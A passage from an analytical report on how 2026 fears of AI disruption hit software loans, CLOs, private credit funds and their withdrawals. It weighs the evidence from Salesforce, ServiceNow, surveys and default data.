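| Workflow software and services | 430 | $93 billion (57%) | 7% | 97.4 cents | 91.1 cents |
| Easily copied tools | 80 | $16 billion (10%) | 18% | 92.5 cents | 81.2 cents |

The 33%, 57% and 10% are shares of the money owed, although Li and colleagues describe them as shares of issuers. The shares by number of companies are 19%, 68% and 13%.

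Loans to the makers of easily copied tools fell furthest, by 11 cents. But these companies were already weaker in January, with lower loan prices and wider spreads, so fear of AI may explain only part of the difference. The other two classes don't fit the theory, because loans to core-system companies fell slightly more than loans to workflow companies, and more of them were rated CCC. Li and colleagues suggest that the workflow companies may have had stronger finances.

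The classification rests largely on opinion. Its criteria are sensible: the cost of switching, how deeply customers have built the product into their work, the supplier's data, and regulation. But Li and colleagues don't score companies on them, so another analyst could easily sort the companies differently. Gen Digital, which owns Norton, is in the most vulnerable class, while McAfee is in the middle one, although both sell antivirus software to consumers. CLOs hold almost $3.2 billion of McAfee's debt, so moving McAfee into the most vulnerable class would enlarge that class by about a fifth.

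The study's conclusion that investors had oversold the two safer classes is also weak. Li and colleagues used a credit model to estimate how many defaults the loan prices implied, then compared the increase since January with increases during earlier technological shifts. For core systems, they assumed that such shifts cause no extra defaults, so any price fall beyond the general market's would look excessive.

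### What would a wave of downgrades do?

Li and colleagues also estimated how far downgrades would push CLOs over the CCC limit. In their moderate scenario, companies that make easily copied tools lose one rating step. In the severe scenario, those companies lose two steps and workflow companies lose one.

| CLOs | CCC loans in March | Moderate scenario | Severe scenario | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
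| Syndicated loans, still reinvesting | 6.2% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Syndicated loans, no longer reinvesting | 14.4% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 7.5% |
| Private loans | 11.8% | 12.3% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

For its first few years, a CLO can use repayments to buy new loans. After that, its manager has much less freedom to replace weak loans, which helps explain why older CLOs hold more CCC debt. Of the 20 managers with the most software loans, four already held more than 7.5% CCC debt on average. Seven would exceed that level in the moderate scenario, and all 20 would in the severe one.

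A CLO can go over the limit and still pass the test, however. In May 2025, 13.8% of the reinvesting CLOs in an S&P index were over the limit, yet the average CLO's junior ratio was 3.73 percentage points above the required level, according to S&P Global Ratings' *SF Credit Brief CLO Insights 2025 U.S. BSL Index* (2025). By February 2026, this cushion had shrunk to 3.49 points, according to Wang's figures. The imaginary CLO started with a cushion of only about 1 point. With 3.49 points, it would fail only once CCC loans reached about 19% of the pool, assuming the same price of 75 cents. Many reinvesting CLOs would therefore pass their tests even in the severe scenario.

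Private credit CLOs hold more software loans and have a much higher limit, which Li and colleagues describe as better structural protection. The higher limit protects the owners' income, but it is less clearly good for bondholders, because the CLO starts diverting cash to them later.

BNP Paribas estimated that if half of software loans fell to CCC, only about 17% of BBB-rated CLO bonds would be downgraded, according to Creditflux's *CLO managers brace for software loan maturity wall*. S&P did not expect a wave of software downgrades and thought AI would affect borrowers gradually and unevenly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Won’t Trigger Wave of Downgrades in Software Sector, S&P Says* (2026).

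### Why managers mostly sold their better loans

CLO managers' exposure to software varied widely when the selloff began. Wang found that among American managers with more than $1 billion in syndicated-loan CLOs, software's share ranged from 3% at Black Diamond to 24% at Golub. Fu reported that the average was 11.1% in Barclays' loan-level data, slightly below software's 12.1% share of the loan index.

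Some managers with a lot of software loans, or with a refinancing coming up, cut their holdings, Al Remeza of Moody's said in Reuters' *Analysis-Debt investors offloading exposure to software companies is latest sign of pain* (2026). Others saw a chance to buy. The test helps explain why the sellers mostly chose better loans. If the imaginary CLO sells $10 million of B-minus loans at 80 cents on the dollar, it replaces loans that count as $10 million with $8 million in cash and loses half of its cushion. Selling $10 million of loans at 96 cents reduces the cushion by only $400,000. A manager who fears a downgrade may prefer to wait, because the low-priced loan still counts at full value in the test until the downgrade comes.

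By contrast, a CLO that buys $10 million of sound loans for $9.1 million can usually count the full $10 million, although contracts often count very cheap purchases at the price paid. Li and colleagues thought managers could use the selloff to strengthen their CLOs this way. But Gavin Zhu of Barclays told Reuters that managers with few software loans still saw no strong reason to buy more.

### Did CLOs fail their tests?

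A few CLOs failed tests, but software was probably not their main problem. In February, 7.1% of American CLOs that hold syndicated loans failed their most junior test, up from 6.6% in January and 5% a year earlier, so most of these failures came before the February rout.

Wang later found that only 11 of the 1,795 CLOs still reinvesting, or 0.6%, had failed a test in 2026, and three of those had recovered. Most of the failures happened during February's selloff. Fortress managed five of the 11.

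The failing CLOs held less technology debt than the passing ones, and more debt from consumer, materials and utility companies. CCC loans averaged 10.5% of the pool in the eight CLOs that were still failing, compared with about 5.7% in those that passed. February's lower prices may have moved some CLOs that already held too many weak loans from passing to failing.

The feared downgrades had not shown up in CLOs' overall CCC holdings by September. EconoTimes' *Egan-Jones Says Metrics in Rated CLOs Held Steady in September* (2026) reports that the rating agency put the median share of loans rated CCC+ or lower at 6.1%, little changed or slightly lower. Egan-Jones tends to be more generous than other agencies, but a large wave of downgrades would probably have shown up even in its figures. It still considered software the weakest sector. The danger remains because about $45 billion of software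 loans rated B-minus or lower fall due in 2028 and 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026).

### Who lost money?

Holders of AAA bonds lost little. Lee reported that one CLO sold AAA bonds in early February at a spread of 1.14 percentage points, a recent low. Spreads then widened, especially for private credit CLOs, whose AAA spreads rose by about 0.3 points from January, to nearly 1.7, according to Octus' *Private credit CLOs bear brunt of software volatility* (2026). An increase of that size lowers the price of an existing bond with five years left by a little over 1 cent on the dollar.

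Junior bonds are more exposed. *CLOs Uncovered*, by PGIM, an asset manager that prefers senior CLO bonds, compares the market value of a CLO's loans with what the CLO owes. By mid-2026 the loans behind the average BB bond were worth about 105% of that bond and everything ranked above it, so a further 5% fall in loan prices would have erased that margin. About 7% of BB bonds were no longer fully covered. Their holders would lose money if the CLO sold all its loans at once, but could still be repaid in full if loan prices recovered or enough borrowers repaid.

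PGIM blames years of accumulated credit problems as well as AI. It counted more than 100 S&P downgrades of junior American CLO bonds in 2025, before the selloff. PGIM's *The Case of AI Disruption and CLO Dispersion* (2026) describes one manager that held less software debt than the market but still had unusually large price swings because of its other holdings.

The owners of CLO equity lost the most. Oxford Lane, a listed fund that invests mainly in CLO equity, reported that its net asset value fell 32%, from $15.51 a share at the end of December to $10.56 at the end of March. It estimated about $11.27 at the end of April (Oxford Lane, 2026). In November it reported another decline (Jones, 2026, *Oxford Lane Capital (NASDAQ:OXLC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results*). Some similar funds had fallen by more than half from their peaks, and several had cut their monthly payouts by 40% or more,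 according to Octus' *CLO equity funds face structural headwinds as NAV erosion deepens*.

AI was only one cause of these losses. Buyers of CLO equity had withdrawn, lowering prices further, and borrowers had been persuading lenders to accept lower interest. Wang reports that the average spread on CLOs' loans fell by 0.27 percentage points in a year. For the imaginary CLO, that would cost the owners almost $1.4 million a year, or about a tenth of their income. Payouts to CLO owners over the four quarters to March were the lowest since 2018, but the number of CLOs paying their owners nothing fell by 42 in the latest quarter, to 194.

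### New CLOs

Managers kept launching CLOs despite the selloff. In March, JPMorgan expected supply to fall by 25% in 2026, to about $150 billion. But in June, S&P Global's *Inside U.S. CLO Markets* (2026) described a strong, if uneven, start to the year. In Europe, managers had issued €27.7 billion of new CLOs by 19 June, the same as a year earlier, according to PitchBook.

Octus reported a slowdown in new CLOs after the selloff. CLOs, especially private credit CLOs, had to offer higher interest on their bonds, but the interest on their loans had barely risen, so less was left for the owners. Some managers who had planned to extend the life of an existing CLO, which usually requires new money from owners, settled for replacing its bonds. But S&P Global reported in June that private credit CLOs were expanding, and by July private lenders were increasingly using CLOs to raise cash as their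 own investors asked for money back, according to Bockmann (2026), in *Real estate’s CLO experience flashes warning signs for private credit*.

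## Why did investors sell private credit funds and ask for their money back?

On 3 February, shares in Blue Owl fell as much as 13%, and shares in Ares, KKR and TPG were each down more than 10% at one point. These companies earn fees for managing investment funds. The funds own the loans, and most of the money in the funds belongs to outside investors, who bear the losses if borrowers fail.

A manager can still lose far more in fees from withdrawals than from loan losses. Suppose it charges 1.25% a year on $100 billion. If a fifth of that money is in software loans and they lose 7%, as traded software loans had by the end of February, its fees fall by only 1.4%. But if investors withdraw 5% every quarter and no new money comes in, its fees are down by almost a fifth after a year. Blue Owl's shares later rose 8% on news that withdrawal requests at two of its funds had eased slightly, according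 to The Standard's *Blue Owl keeps withdrawal limits even as redemption pressure modestly eases*. KKR and TPG faced a second risk because they also run buyout funds, and a software company's owners lose money before its lenders do.

Investors had begun to leave private credit before the February selloff. Bloomberg's *Private Credit’s Biggest BDCs Grappling With Investor Exodus* (2026) reported that they asked to withdraw more than $2.9 billion from large unlisted lending funds in the last quarter of 2025. It cited lower returns and fears about credit quality. The Federal Reserve also mentions several large corporate defaults and worries about AI. Software had become the largest sector in private credit portfolios, so the selloff gave already nervous investors another reason to withdraw.

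### Two ways to leave a fund

The imaginary BDC from the first section, with $100 million of loans and $50 million of debt, has a net asset value of $50 million. Suppose it has 5 million shares, so its net asset value is $10 per share.

An investor who wants to leave a listed BDC sells the shares to someone else on the stock exchange. The buyer might pay only $8.50 for a $10 share, a 15% discount, but the fund pays nothing and doesn't have to sell any loans. An unlisted BDC has to buy the shares back itself, so it has to find the full $10 in cash.

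Listed BDCs' shares fell about 10% on average between October 2025 and February 2026, and their discounts to net asset value widened, according to BIS. Losses on software loans alone would not explain a fall that large. If a fifth of the imaginary fund's loans are to software companies and lose 7%, the portfolio loses 1.4%. Because the fund has borrowed half its money, investors lose 2.8%. Shareholders must have expected larger losses, doubted the funds' valuations of other loans, or worried about something else, such as lower interest rates reducing income from floating-rate loans.

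### Did shareholders single out the software lenders?

The two BIS findings mentioned earlier seem to conflict on this. Shares in BDCs with a lot of software lending did about 5 percentage points worse than those of other BDCs, but Avalos and colleagues found no discount for software.

The March study, which found the 5-point gap, measured share performance, whereas the July study compared price-to-dividend ratios. A share that costs $10 and pays $1 a year has a ratio of 10. If the price falls to $9 and the dividend to 90 cents, shareholders have lost 10% of their money but the ratio is still 10. The two groups' ratios had also converged from the second half of 2025. If software lenders' ratio had been higher before then, it would have come down because their shares did worse than the others'.

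The July study also sorted the BDCs by how much they had lent to software companies in 2020 and compared the top third with the bottom third, 17 funds in each. Software lending grew quickly after 2020, so a fund in the bottom third could have had many software loans by 2026, which would make a discount harder to find.

The March result is therefore better evidence of how shareholders reacted to the selloff, though other differences between the funds could explain some of the 5 points. Avalos and colleagues suggest that many people hold BDCs for their dividends, so a slowly growing risk may not affect the price while the dividends continue.

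### How private lenders had priced the risk

Lenders were charging nothing extra for AI risk before February, according to the loan data in the July study. By late 2025, software companies, other technology companies and borrowers in other industries all paid similar spreads. The data end in 2025, so they can't show whether lenders changed their terms after February.

Avalos and colleagues found much the same in a statistical comparison of 2,302 borrowers at 208 BDCs. Software and other technology loans had similar spreads even after they adjusted for the lender, the date, and the loan's size and length. Yet about three quarters of BDCs' software lending went to makers of productivity, workflow and similar tools, which AI could most directly replace.

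Lenders could have charged software companies similar spreads without being careless, if they chose only companies as safe as their other borrowers or if AI is less of a threat than investors feared. But spreads had been falling everywhere, fastest on new loans, as private lenders competed for business. Unlisted BDCs, whose investors could ask for cash, charged less than listed ones, so they earned less to make up for future losses.

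Different funds often own loans to the same companies. About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from less than 10% in 2015. If Quillmere, the imaginary payroll-software company, had nine BDC lenders and stopped paying, all nine would have to report the problem at about the same time. A few large funds would have lent most of the money, since the ten largest software lenders hold more than half of the loans.

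Avalos and colleagues estimate that unlisted BDCs hold only about a quarter of BDCs' software loans, or roughly $29 billion. That seems low, because the Federal Reserve counts $306 billion of assets in perpetual-life BDCs, the unlisted kind that regularly buys back shares, and this is more than half of the roughly $550 billion in all BDCs. Either these funds own much less software debt than listed ones, or the two sources classify the funds differently.

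### Why it can pay to leave first

If an unlisted fund's manager values its loans too highly, investors who leave get too much, and those who stay pay for it.

Suppose the imaginary fund still values its loans at $100 million, but a buyer would pay only $95 million. After the fund's $50 million of debt, its shares are really worth $9 each, and the fund is still paying $10. If it can raise the cash at no extra cost, this is what happens to the investors who stay:

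| Share of investors who leave | Cash the fund pays them | True value of each remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $9.00 |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $8.95 |
| 10% | $5 million | $8.89 |
| 50% | $25 million | $8.00 |

If only a few investors leave, the others are barely affected, but if half leave, the rest lose twice as much as they would have if everyone had stayed. An investor who expects many others to leave therefore has a good reason to leave too, even without a strong opinion about AI.

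The Congressional Research Service's *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions* describes the same incentive and gives an example of how late a write-down can come. BlackRock reportedly cut its valuation of one private loan from 100 cents on the dollar to zero within three months. An investor who left a fund holding that loan at the start of that period would have been better off than one who left at the end.

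### How far did funds mark down their loans?

At least one large fund's valuation moved much less than the value of traded loans. Blue Owl Credit Income Corp. (OCIC) paid out $988 million for first-quarter redemption requests while its net asset value held steady, AltsWire reported. Traded software loans lost almost 6% in that quarter.

OCIC has about $1.90 of assets for every dollar of investors' money, judging by the size of its withdrawal requests. If a fifth of its loans were to software companies, as is typical of BDCs, marking those loans down by 6% would have cut its net asset value by a little over 2%. The fund probably marked its software loans down by much less, unless its other holdings gained value.

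A private credit fund can reasonably argue that its valuations should move more slowly than prices in the loan market. Managers were selling traded loans in a hurry in February, and some prices recovered in March. A private lender that plans to hold a loan until the borrower repays it may never have to sell at such a price. But an unlisted fund pays departing investors based on its own valuation. If it values a loan at 100 cents on the dollar when the loan would sell for only 94, the remaining investors bear the risk that the loan never recovers.

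Funds do make large write-downs once a borrower stops paying. According to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, software loans that had stopped earning interest at another Blue Owl fund, Blue Owl Technology Finance, made up 0.6% of the portfolio at their original cost but only 0.1% at their current value, so the fund must have written off most of their value. Loans to companies like Quillmere are harder to value, because such a company might pay every instalment until 2029 and then fail to refinance.

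Valuation disputes can also lead a fund to stop withdrawals altogether. In Australia, Metrics Credit Partners froze withdrawals from some of its unlisted funds after its auditor, KPMG, declined to sign off on the accounts of three listed ones. The two firms disagreed about the value of commercial property, among other things, so the software selloff did not cause the freeze.

### What a 5% cap does

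If investors ask to redeem 10% of a fund's shares and the usual 5% cap applies, each receives half of what they asked for. Someone who asks for $10,000 gets $5,000 and can ask for the rest next time.

Almost everyone in the queue is out after two quarters if nobody else asks to leave, but the queue never gets shorter if more investors ask for another 5% every quarter. At a fund where investors ask for 40%, each receives about 12 cents of every dollar requested. Paying them all would take around ten quarters, even if no one else joined the queue.

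The cap reduces the harm to investors who stay, because the fund pays out less at a price that may be too high. It also gives the manager time to raise cash without selling loans at low prices. But investors who expect a queue may ask early, or ask for $20,000 in the hope of getting $10,000. Requests are therefore an imperfect measure of how much money people want back, and adding up several quarters of them counts unpaid requests more than once.

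Managers of perpetual-life BDCs can buy back more than 5%, or nothing. Interval funds, another kind of fund for individual investors, have to accept requests for at least 5%. The Federal Reserve estimated net assets at $161 billion for perpetual-life BDCs and $80 billion for interval funds.

### Do the funds have enough cash?

*The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, 2026) concludes that cash and scheduled loan repayments can't cover withdrawals of 5% every quarter. Companies usually repay most of a loan at the end of its term, and new investors stop arriving when existing ones want to leave. The funds have dealt with the shortfall by selling hard-to-sell loans, borrowing more, or delaying payments to investors.

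Each of these can hurt the investors who stay. Suppose the imaginary BDC, whose valuation is now correct, pays out 5% in each of four quarters and borrows all the money. It pays $9.3 million in total, which raises its debt to $59.3 million and reduces its net asset value to $40.7 million. It now owes $1.46 for every dollar of investors' money, up from $1. A 5% loss on its loans would cost the remaining investors 12%, up from 10%.

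Selling loans avoids the extra debt, but the fund may get a poor price. If it sells its best loans because they are easiest to sell, the remaining investors hold a weaker portfolio.

Fang and colleagues therefore argue that caps slow withdrawals but do not remove the incentive to leave before others do. They also found that inflated valuations, the problem in the table above, had amplified the recent withdrawals.

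The Federal Reserve was less worried in May. It found that the ten largest perpetual-life BDCs, which held 80% of the sector's assets, could meet withdrawals of 5% a quarter for at least three quarters using cash, available bank credit and money from new investors. This is largely compatible with what Fang and colleagues found. They asked whether the funds could pay without borrowing or selling loans, whereas the Federal Reserve counted bank credit as a source of cash. Its estimate shows that the largest funds were unlikely to run out of money soon, but it doesn't rule out that withdrawals harmed the investors who stayed.

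### Withdrawals in 2026

The table shows the share of each fund that investors asked to withdraw. The first-quarter figures for Blue Owl come from PE Insights' *Blue Owl caps fund withdrawals as private credit demand recalibrates*, and those for Apollo and Ares come from Ferrante's comparison of the large funds.

| Fund | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | What the fund paid |
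|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone Private Credit Fund (BCRED) | 7.9% | about 10% | about 10% | about 9% | Everything in the first quarter, about 5% in each later one |
| Blue Owl Credit Income (OCIC) | 21.9% | 18.8% | 16.8% | – | 5% in the first two quarters |
| Blue Owl Technology Income (OTIC) | 40.7% | 38.1% | 39% | – | 5% in the first two quarters |
| Apollo Debt Solutions | 11.2% | 16.8% | – | – | 5% in both quarters |
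| Ares's unlisted BDC | 11.6% | – | – | – | 5% |
| Goldman Sachs Private Credit | – | 3.2% | 2% | – | Everything in the second quarter |

**Blackstone** was the exception in the first quarter. Its board raised the cap on withdrawals to 7%, but requests still exceeded it by 0.9% of the fund. Morningstar reported that Blackstone and its employees covered the difference by putting $400 million into a fund through which foreign investors hold BCRED. The new money offset withdrawals from that fund and reduced BCRED's net requests to 7%.

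Blackstone paid everyone, so it didn't have to tell investors that they couldn't have all their money. It may also have hoped that fewer would ask next time. Instead, requests rose to about 10%, or $4.5 billion, and Blackstone went back to its 5% cap, leaving $2.3 billion unpaid, according to CRE Daily's *BCRED Holds 5% Repurchase Cap as Requests Hit $4.3B*. Investors who asked in both the second and third quarters could expect to receive half their money the first time and half of the remainder the second, or about 75% within roughly 90 days.

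It is hard to say whether paying in full was a mistake, because requests rose even more at Apollo, which capped its payments in the first quarter. If everyone Apollo hadn't paid asked again, they would account for about 6.5 points of the 16.8% requested in the second quarter. The other 10 points or so would be new requests, about the same as at BCRED, where the whole 10% was new. Avalos and colleagues saw a different danger, which is that a manager that protects its reputation by paying more than it has to uses up cash the fund may need later.

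Blue Owl received the largest requests. Investors asked its two funds for $5.4 billion in the first quarter, $4.7 billion in the second and $4.2 billion in the third. Blue Owl said that most of OCIC's third-quarter requests came from investors whose earlier requests hadn't been paid in full.

Part of this decline came from the funds paying out some of the earlier requests. After the second quarter, OCIC still had unmet requests for about 14.5% of its remaining shares. Investors asked to redeem 16.8% in the third quarter, so at least 2 percentage points were new or larger requests. OTIC, which specialises in technology loans, had unmet requests for nearly 35%, and investors then asked for 39%, so at least 4 points were new or larger requests.

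OTIC could have paid much more than it did. AltsWire reported that OTIC had $1.3 billion of cash and other liquidity in the second quarter, nine times what it needed for the 5% payment. Paying the full amount investors asked for, about $1.1 billion, would have used most of that liquidity and left the remaining investors with a much smaller fund holding much the same software loans.

Evidently, not all private credit investors were trying to leave. Goldman's fund received far fewer withdrawal requests and still attracted about $400 million of new money in the third quarter.

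Wang, in *BDC Redemption Requests Exceed 10% in Q2*, identifies software exposure as the main driver of requests and also points to funds with many individual investors. The two Blue Owl funds support the software explanation, since they have the same manager and the same cap, but the technology fund received about twice the share of requests. Wang also thought some investors were acting against the evidence on the loans' performance. Blue Owl similarly complained of a "meaningful disconnect" between investors' mood and its funds' results, although it has an interest in saying so.

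Redemption requests were heaviest at the largest funds. Requests across all unlisted BDCs rose from 9.67% of net assets in the first quarter to 11.12% in the second, but the median fund's requests were only 3.24%. More than half of the funds could therefore have paid every request in full without exceeding a 5% cap. The median had been 0.64% at the start of 2025 and had risen every quarter since.

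### Are investors still leaving?

Investors asked for $15.6 billion back in the second quarter, up from $13.9 billion in the first, but received $5.9 billion, down from $7.4 billion. These figures come from the research firm Robert A. Stanger, as reported by Cobalt Intelligence. Blackstone's return to its cap probably accounts for most of the drop in payments. *Investors pull $12.7 billion from nontraded BDCs in the first half* (Kelly, 2026) gives the same second-quarter payments, but its first-half total implies about $6.8 billion in the first quarter, perhaps because it covers fewer kinds of fund.

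Net flows, meaning new investment minus withdrawals, are a better measure of the pressure on the funds. The Federal Reserve's May report found that withdrawals from perpetual-life BDCs somewhat exceeded new investment in the first quarter, for the first time since these funds began. 凤凰网's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report, says that net flows were still negative and that funds were still limiting withdrawals. BDC share prices had also fallen again.

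New investment in the funds has been shrinking. Stanger counted about $500 million in May, the lowest monthly total in at least 18 months. At May's pace, the funds would have taken in $1.5 billion in the second quarter while paying out $5.9 billion. Glenn Schorr, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, said in October that weak sales of new shares might have become a more lasting problem than withdrawals.

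By then, the rating agency Fitch thought withdrawals were slowing but still significant (Kelly, 2026, *Pace of investors selling nontraded BDCs slows but remains significant, says Fitch*). Withdrawal requests at BlackRock's main private credit fund had also fallen in the third quarter, according to KSL's *BlackRock private credit fund redemption requests ease in third quarter*.

Blackstone's latest figures fit this pattern. 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%* (2026) reported that Blackstone estimated fourth-quarter requests at $3.7 billion, 13% less than in the third quarter, and expected to pay about 55% of them. Many came from investors still waiting for the rest of their money. But even if investors had resubmitted every unpaid third-quarter request, those would account for only a little over 5 points of the 9%, so investors were still making new requests. 中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落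 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026) reported on 5 December that sales of new shares in the fund also remained weak.

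## Have software companies since lost business or defaulted?

In early February, the fear that AI would take business from software companies was still largely hypothetical. Ford and Reinicke pointed out that ServiceNow and Salesforce had not missed earnings forecasts or told investors they were losing customers to AI. Ten months later, both companies are growing about as fast as before the selloff. Private credit defaults have risen, but software does not seem to be the main reason.

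There is better evidence about these big listed companies than about the private ones that owe most of the debt. Private companies publish little, and a company that loses customers can keep paying its lenders for years.

### Salesforce and ServiceNow

Customers often sign contracts for a year or more, so a software company's revenue mostly reflects decisions they made a while ago. Contracted revenue due in the next twelve months shows lost business sooner, because it shrinks when customers renew for fewer users.

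The figures from before the rout come from announcements by Salesforce (2025) and ServiceNow (2026), and the mid-2026 figures come from their later announcements (Salesforce, 2026; ServiceNow, 2026). The latest results come from Wheatley (2026), *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, and 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of ServiceNow's October earnings call. ServiceNow's 18.5% forecast comes from 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*.

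| Company and quarter | Revenue growth over a year | Growth in contracted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, August to October 2025 | 9% | 11% |
| Salesforce, May to July 2026 | 11% | 14% |
| Salesforce, August to October 2026 | 13% | – |
| Salesforce, forecast to January 2027 | 8 to 10% | 9% |
| ServiceNow subscriptions, October to December 2025 | 21% | 25% |
| ServiceNow subscriptions, April to June 2026 | 24.5% | – |
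| ServiceNow subscriptions, July to September 2026 | 21% | 20.5% |
| ServiceNow subscriptions, forecast to December 2026 | about 22% | 18.5% |

Salesforce's apparent speedup in revenue growth came from acquisitions. Informatica, a data-management company it acquired in November 2025, contributed $470 million to the latest quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by 8 to 9%, much as it did a year earlier. That growth still includes some revenue from Fin, a customer service company that Salesforce finished buying during the quarter.

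The Informatica acquisition also makes Salesforce's forecast for the next quarter look worse than it is. Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier, so the acquisition will add much less to growth. Still, the midpoint of the revenue forecast was about 1% below what analysts expected, and they had hoped for 11% growth in contracted revenue.

Earnings per share are a poor guide to Salesforce's business at the moment. They rose 13% in the latest quarter while net income fell 2.5%, because the company had spent heavily buying back its shares.

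Growth in ServiceNow's contracted revenue dropped from 25% in December to 20.5% in September, but excluding the effect of exchange rates it was 21% both times. The 18.5% forecast may be the first sign of a slowdown. Part of ServiceNow's growth came from acquisitions, including the security company Armis.

ServiceNow missed an earnings forecast in the third quarter of 2026, its first miss in six quarters. It earned an adjusted $1.00 a share, against an expected $1.02. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the miss to acquisition costs, and 钛媒体 mentions lower interest income and the cost of debt for the Armis purchase, but neither attributes it to lost customers.

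### Seats, renewals and AI income

Customers renewed 98% of ServiceNow's expiring business in the third quarter, compared with 86% in the 2023 survey of private software companies. But a customer that renews for 10% fewer users may count as a full renewal, depending on how the company calculates its rate.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that the seats customers buy for their employees were "durable". A count of paid seats would be better evidence. He also said Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with all types of customer. This makes its revenue safer for now, but customers who want fewer seats will have to wait longer to cut them, so any damage will take longer to show.

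ServiceNow and Salesforce are both earning more from AI. ServiceNow began the year aiming for $1 billion of annual AI contracts by December, and has since raised the target to $1.5 billion and then to $1.7 billion, about a tenth of its yearly subscription revenue. Agentforce, Salesforce's line of AI agents, had more than $1.5 billion of annual recurring revenue in July, up over 240% in a year. That is only about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the full year, and Salesforce widened the definition of Agentforce that quarter to include its Slackbot assistant and another product. Some of the AI income at both companies may also have replaced income from older subscriptions.

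Salesforce's customers can increasingly use its product without opening it. In December the company released a plug-in that lets salespeople update their records by talking to ChatGPT, and it already had similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive, argued that customers still rely on Salesforce for the permissions, workflows and controls behind each request. That is a good reason to keep paying for it, but customers might pay less for a program their employees seldom see.

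The two companies are also a favourable sample, so their results are little evidence of how a small company with one easily copied product has fared. In February, Morgan Stanley named both among the companies best placed to add AI to their own products, and Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) shows that ServiceNow's forecasts were already beating expectations in January.

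The number of active buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr fell 21.9% in a year, and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5%, according to Malo and colleagues. Fiverr's managers partly blamed AI for lower demand for the work that is easiest to automate. Fiverr sells people's labour rather than software, so its customers could switch to AI without replacing a system that holds their records.

### Are customers building their own software?

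A software company's accounts don't show the sales it never made. The best evidence of those missing sales is the survey mentioned earlier, in which 32% of respondents said their organisations had skipped software purchases because they could use coding agents instead. The consultancy McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted them by each country's share of the world economy.

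The survey does not measure lost spending, because an organisation that skipped a $300 PDF tool counts the same as one that skipped a $3 million payroll system. Suppose that 32% of all organisations skipped a purchase and every organisation has the same software budget. If the skipped purchases were worth 1% of those organisations' budgets, software companies lost about 0.3% of their sales. If they were worth 20%, the loss was more than 6%. Some organisations might never have bought the product anyway, and others may go back to buying if their homemade version is unreliable.

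US investment figures show no shift from buying software to writing it in-house. Packaged software, meaning standard products sold to many customers, rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. Software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The remainder, custom software that outside firms write to order, must have fallen from 39.7% to 37.1%, so packaged software gained share mostly at the expense of these firms.

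These figures could easily miss the change that investors feared. Government statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay their programmers. If ten programmers use agents to build twice as much on the same salaries, measured investment stays the same. The figures also end in 2025, before Anthropic released Cowork.

Malo and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Among 13,338 developers who build software in-house, 77% wrote small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team, while only 19% said they were replacing a paid supplier. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but their answers suggest that much in-house software does jobs that no product on the market did, or at least none the organisation was paying for.

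Installations of some commercial products have grown alongside those of free alternatives. Programmers use Postman to test connections between programs. Its installations through Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026, while those of Bruno, a free competitor, rose from almost none to 75,820. These figures don't measure paid subscriptions, and Postman might have grown faster without Bruno.

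AI agents can now produce a lot of software quickly. In early October, an open-source project called Craft set out to copy 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days its contributors published more than 2.6 million lines of code, and AI tools were credited as co-authors on at least 61% of the changes. According to the project's own plans, the typical program was only half ready for real work, which is much less finished than a hotel chain would want its payroll system to be.

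Software companies have not made large job cuts either. American software publishers had 652,900 employees in August 2026, less than 2% below their peak in November 2022.

### How many borrowers have defaulted?

*Record Default Rate Hits US Private Credit Market in April* (Moran, 2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch's private credit default rate rose from 5.7% in March 2026 to 6% in April. This was the highest rate since the series began, though it began only in August 2024. Fitch tracks about 1,500 American companies, so roughly 90 of them had defaulted in the year to April if the rate covers twelve months, as default rates usually do.

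Fitch listed none of April's ten new defaults under software. Four were industrial and manufacturing companies and two were in business services. Consumer products, transport, pharmaceuticals and cable had one each.

One month without a software default proves little, because if a fifth of the borrowers were software companies and they failed as often as the others, there would be about an 11% chance that none of the ten defaults was in software. Also, one of the business services companies could be a software company under another label, as sometimes happens in funds' own reports.

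Consumer products had the highest default rate of any major sector, at slightly above 11%, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Fitch warned that inflation linked to the conflict in the Middle East was squeezing household budgets. Moran places AI "at the heart" of private credit's troubles. That fairly describes why investors were withdrawing their money, but the April defaults don't support it as an explanation for why borrowers failed.

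The few figures for software alone are also low. At Blue Owl Technology Finance, for example, software loans that had stopped earning interest made up 0.6% of the portfolio at cost. This is one fund, and its manager decides when to stop counting the interest on a doubtful loan.

The 6% default rate is far above the 1.29% for American leveraged loans in January. Private credit borrowers are often smaller, but the definition of default can matter just as much. Suppose one of 100 borrowers goes bankrupt and four others persuade their lenders to accept late repayment because they can't pay on time. The default rate is 1% if only missed payments and bankruptcies count, and 5% if forced renegotiations count too.

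Fitch's figures seem to include some of these milder events. In April, Fitch also recorded four "serial defaulters", companies that had defaulted more than once. A company can default again only if it survived the first default, usually because its lenders agreed to new terms.

### AI, interest rates or too much debt?

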